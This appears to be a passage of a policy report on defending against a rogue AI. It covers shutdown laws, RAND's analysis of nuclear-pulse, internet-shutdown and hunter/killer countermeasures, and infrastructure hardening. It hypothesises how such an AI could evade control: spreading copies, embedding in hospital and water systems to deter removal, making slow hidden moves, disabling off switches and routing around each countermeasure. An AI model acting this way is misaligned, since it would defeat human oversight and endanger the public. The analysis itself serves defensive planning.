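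Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump rejected global rules that might hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That same week, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Public reports do not make clear whether the next round of the AI dialogue, due by the end of November, took place or whether the incident channel is working.

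A working channel would reduce the attribution problem without solving it. American officials would learn little from Beijing denying responsibility for an attack, because a guilty government would deny it too. They would learn more from evidence that a guilty government would find hard to produce, such as detailed records of the same agents damaging Chinese power stations. China might hesitate to share those records, since they would also show its power stations' weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

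Both governments would also have to trust the line, since an AI that got into it might send a false alert or suppress a true one. Regular contact between the same few people would make such interference harder, because they could ask each other questions that an outsider could not answer.

### Proposals for a power to order a shutdown

American law has changed less than diplomacy. The United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but the government can sometimes use older powers. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports Anthropic's statement that access to two of its models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export-control restrictions and resumed on 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended. Officials can therefore interrupt a service quickly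 when a domestic company complies. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, and lawmakers have proposed several more direct powers.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal government | Introduced in the House |
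| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Draft sent to lawmakers |
| California's recommendations | State officials, with court review afterwards | Not binding |

The Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and would fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In Olson's terms, the fine would give each company a reason of its own to comply. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, then, because that began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, whereas the agents in RAND's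 scenario had spread around the world within about a week.

California's plan would be faster. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would stand while a court reviewed it. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours, or within 24 if a catastrophe was imminent.

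Anthropic's draft sets a higher threshold for suspending a model and gives the decision to fewer people. A judge could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles would not have met that threshold by themselves, though the likelihood of further attacks might have. The draft would also bar every other federal department from suspending a model. This would prevent agencies from issuing conflicting orders and protect companies, including Anthropic, from hasty ones. It would also leave the country dependent on one court and one department during an attack that might disable either.

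All these proposals mainly target companies that develop AI models. RAND's players wanted a broader power to switch off infected robots, vehicles and infrastructure that belong to thousands of other owners. An order to a developer can stop the copies on its own servers, but it may do little about copies that have escaped. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If those servers were abroad, American officials would need another government to act, and none of the proposals could compel it to.

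## Countermeasures that would damage the people using them

Other governments might take weeks to agree to act against copies of a rogue AI on their territory. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice: exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground to destroy electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI against the rogue one. All three would damage or risk damaging systems that people need.

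Vermeer assumes the worst case, in which the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, threatens an imminent catastrophe and may be able to survive without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or bargain with the AI. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he complains that people propose "wild options" without considering whether these would work or would create as many problems as they solve.

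### A nuclear explosion at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in the wires and circuits below. Vermeer concentrates on the first part of the pulse, a very short, intense burst that can burn out small components. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A larger bomb would not help much, because above a certain size the field hardly gets any stronger.

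A windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse's field to a tenth, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks the materials and design of large data centres may protect them especially well. Long wires collect more energy than short ones, and a slower, later part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to power lines and the equipment connected to them. The attack might therefore harm the power grid more than the AI's chips, though losing the grid could harm the AI too.

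One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, by an unknown interval, to let the atmosphere recover.

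The evidence on how much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would disable is poor. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the pulse put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Nobody has tried such an explosion on modern electronics. Vermeer thinks the effects are probably unknowable without an actual explosion.

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. But a global attack would mean exploding them above other countries, whose governments would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war. Those with nuclear weapons might fire back unless Washington had convinced them beforehand that it was not starting one.

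Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. It would make sense only against a threat to the survival of the US government or humanity, and only if it harmed the AI's plans more than people's ability to keep resisting. An AI with shielded robots or back-up copies might recover before people did. If people knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to that data centre or region instead.

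### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its existing copies from coordinating. The internet consists of many separately owned networks and has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to interrupt it.

| Method | Who would have to act | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks advertise to one another | Most or all of the largest "Tier 1" network companies, many of them outside the United States | Set up new routes through smaller or private networks |
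| Disable the root of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Use satellites, private links and whatever cables remain |

Egypt used the first method on its own networks in January 2011. On the government's orders, internet providers withdrew nearly all their routes within about half an hour, and most of the country stayed offline for five days. The OECD put the direct cost at $90 million or more. A global version would need companies in many countries to act almost simultaneously, and their automatic monitoring systems might reverse the change. Vermeer also considers attacking the cryptographic certificates that some networks use to check one another's routes, but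 too few networks use them for this to affect most of the internet.

The domain name system looks easier to disable. Three of the nine American organisations that run its root servers belong to the US government, and the three foreign operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day, once the copies that other networks keep have expired. But this could easily hurt people more than the AI, because domain names exist mainly for people's convenience and an AI could store the numerical addresses instead. Conficker's upgraded machines had already got round blocked names by passing updates directly to one another.

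Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as the private links of large companies. But traffic is heavily concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most of it.

Cutting network links would slow the AI's spread much more than its coordination. Over a surviving link of 10 megabits per second, a 10-terabyte model would take about 93 days to copy, while a one-kilobyte instruction would take less than a thousandth of a second. Copies already in place could keep working together.

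During an internet shutdown, people would lose much of their banking, emergency services, industrial control and military communication. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Vermeer points out that people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the search.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option uses narrow AI tools with little or no autonomy, and he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would enter the same machines and delete the rogue AI.

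The vermin would need to break into computers and adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would also have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue might find and use it first. The vermin would also harm the machines' legitimate owners. If the vermin took 90 per cent of the capacity of a server that a rogue AI shared with a hospital's records system, the AI and the records system would have to share the remaining 10 per cent.

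Hunter/killer AI would do less damage if it worked, and it would have a large advantage in computing power. People could give it whole data centres, whereas the rogue might have to gather computing power from scattered machines whose defenders were resisting. Vermeer suspects that the restraints needed to keep the hunter under human control might make it too weak to beat an unrestrained AI, but removing them could create a second rogue AI.

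A crude version of the hunter appeared in August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, and the US State Department had to shut down part of its network for nine hours to remove it. Welchia's author needed nobody's permission to release it, and a government or company with a hunter/killer AI might be able to release it without anyone's help, although breaking into other people's machines is a crime in most countries.

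Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than an internet shutdown or a nuclear pulse, but he calls them highly speculative. He also suggests combining the three, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit the rogue's spread, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because an AI sent to hunt the rogue needs networks to travel through and data centres to run in, so a shutdown would strand it and the pulse might destroy it.

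### When both sides need the same infrastructure

A rogue AI running on the world's networks would use the same electricity, cables and data centres as everyone else, so people would also lose whatever they disabled. Vermeer's test for the nuclear pulse applies to the other countermeasures too. Measured by usable resources, people improve their relative position only if the AI loses a larger share than they do.

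Upkeep makes this test harder to pass than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people produce 100 units and need 70 for upkeep such as food, heating and hospitals, which leaves 30 for the contest. A blackout that destroys 20 units cuts that to 10, a loss of two-thirds. An AI that holds 10 units and needs one for upkeep has 9 to spare. If the damage to shared infrastructure also takes a fifth of its holdings, it still has 7 to spare. That is a loss of 22 per cent, a third of the proportion that people lose. People could keep 20 units for the contest by rationing their upkeep to 60, but some of them would go cold or hungry.

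The main reply is that the AI depends on this infrastructure more completely than people do. During a blackout, people can still carry water, talk to a neighbour or walk to a data centre with bolt cutters, but chips stop working. People also managed without the internet until a few decades ago. Vermeer's worst case allows for an AI that escapes this dependence by running and repairing its own power stations, but in 2026 people still do that work.

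Both arguments can be right, depending on how long and how complete the outage is. Data centres commonly keep enough diesel to run their generators for a day or two, so a six-hour blackout would cut power to millions of homes without stopping the AI. After two weeks, most of the AI's copies would have stopped. But many water pumps and hospitals would also have run out of generator fuel, and many people could die even if humanity was winning.

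### Why a government might wait too long

An AI could discourage countermeasures by moving into the computers that run hospitals, payments and water supplies. Officials would know that removing it by force would interrupt those services, which could make them hesitate even if the AI made no threat.

Uncertainty makes the hesitation worse, because officials know that a shutdown would do damage but may not know whether the AI is dangerous. Suppose a shutdown would do 10 units of harm whether or not the AI is dangerous, and would prevent 30 units if the AI is dangerous and the shutdown happens today. Officials put the chance that the AI is that dangerous at 20 per cent, so they expect a shutdown to prevent 6 units, and they wait. A week later they are certain, but the AI has spread so far that a shutdown would prevent only 5. The shutdown appears to do more harm than it prevents on both days,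 although acting on the first day would have left people 20 units better off than not acting.

*More thoughts on the human AGI war*, a forum post, suggests that an AI might prolong the first stage by making many slow, hidden moves, none alarming enough to unite people against it. In the example, this would keep the officials' estimate near 20 per cent while the value of a shutdown fell. The post also argues that people can make their own moves before such an AI exists, and would waste that time by waiting.

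The best use of that time may be to make the countermeasure less harmful. If preparation had cut the harm from a shutdown from 10 units to 4, officials would have had reason to act on the first day, when they expected a shutdown to prevent 6. They would also have been wrong four times out of five, so the public would need to be able to tolerate the countermeasure repeatedly.

### Law, norms and reluctance

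Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a related disadvantage in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can.) He worries that having powerful AI on the human side may not be enough, because responsible people would use it within the law and accepted norms and would be reluctant to take drastic steps, even if an effective defence required them. An out-of-control AI would have no such scruples about stealing computing power or causing chaos.

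*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that defensive AI could not in practice operate outside the law, because it would act for people or organisations that courts can hold liable. The "good AI" that AI researcher Yann LeCun expects to stop bad AI might not have permission to do so, and it could provoke a public backlash if it acted anyway.

These restraints can loosen. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States without asking the owners beforehand. A hunter/killer AI might operate there under a similar warrant. But an American court cannot authorise it to enter a server in Brazil, and applying for warrants takes time.

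Some of the reluctance is also sensible. A rule that makes it hard to detonate nuclear weapons over other countries protects people from false alarms and from an AI that wants them to attack one another. A government that removed every restraint to move as fast as a rogue AI would itself become a danger. Byrnes's argument is most persuasive about reversible measures that do little damage, such as disconnecting a suspect server, which defenders may fail to use only because nobody has settled who will be liable.

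### Targeted shutdowns and manual fallbacks

Countermeasures do much less harm to people when they are aimed precisely. One of the hidden cells in Hjalmar Wijk's estimate has 160 H100 chips, which together draw about 224 kilowatts. If investigators know only that the cell is somewhere in a city that uses 1 gigawatt, cutting off the city takes about 4,500 times as much electricity from everyone else as from the cell. If they trace it to a building that uses 1 megawatt, cutting off the building takes only about three and a half times as much from everyone else. Finding the AI may therefore be more useful than having a stronger weapon.

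Even inside a known data centre, an operator may not be able to tell which customer's program is causing the trouble. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, recommends developing ways to find and stop one customer's AI without turning off the whole site or cutting its connections. Jackson also wants infrastructure operators to keep alternative communications and manual controls so they can keep operating if they no longer trust their AI systems. He accepts that these are less efficient and cost money to maintain.

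Jackson argues that countries and companies which manage AI accidents well could overtake those that adopt advanced AI first. He supports this only with analogies to Cold War civil defence and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and with invented figures in which a late adopter with 5 per cent lower accident costs eventually pulls ahead. He deals mainly with accidents short of catastrophe. A rogue AI might look for the fallbacks and attack them, which a faulty one would have no reason to do.

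Real attacks by people provide better evidence. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by travelling to substations and closing the switches by hand. When Maersk was attacked, its staff kept most of its cargo moving without computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though Sulmeyer expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. In Ukraine and at Maersk, the outside world was still working normally and staff still knew how to do the job by hand. Staff can lose that knowledge within a few years of automation unless they practise.

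*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also for RAND, proposes preparing to get through the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes, instead of relying on winning the race to build it. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as missiles that could survive a surprise attack, which reduced the pressure to fire first in a crisis. That history concerns rival states, and a rogue AI may not respond to deterrence as the Soviet Union did. But part of the reasoning still applies, because a country that can withstand a few bad weeks has less reason to use the nuclear pulse.

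Their strategy includes making the "AI ecosystem" itself more resilient, which could also protect a rogue AI. A data centre with a month of fuel and several separate network connections is harder for an enemy to disable, but also harder for its own government to disable if a rogue AI is running there. The internet's redundancy causes the same difficulty for Vermeer's shutdown. Back-up power for hospitals and water pumps does not have this drawback, so long as the AI cannot use it.

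A more ambitious approach would protect infrastructure so well that even a superintelligent AI could not take it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that such an AI would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Their safeguards include air gaps (keeping a computer off every outside network), cryptography, and controls that an AI could bypass only by persuading several people to act together.

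*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their work, replies that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, crossed an air gap to reach Iran's uranium centrifuges. It adds that repeated security checks could take years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly, and that few leaders yet see a reason to begin. The commentary still supports the attempt, partly because the same defences would work against terrorists, hostile states and a company trying to seize power. Manual controls and back-up generators are also useful in storms, so a government could pay for them without persuading voters that an AI might go rogue.
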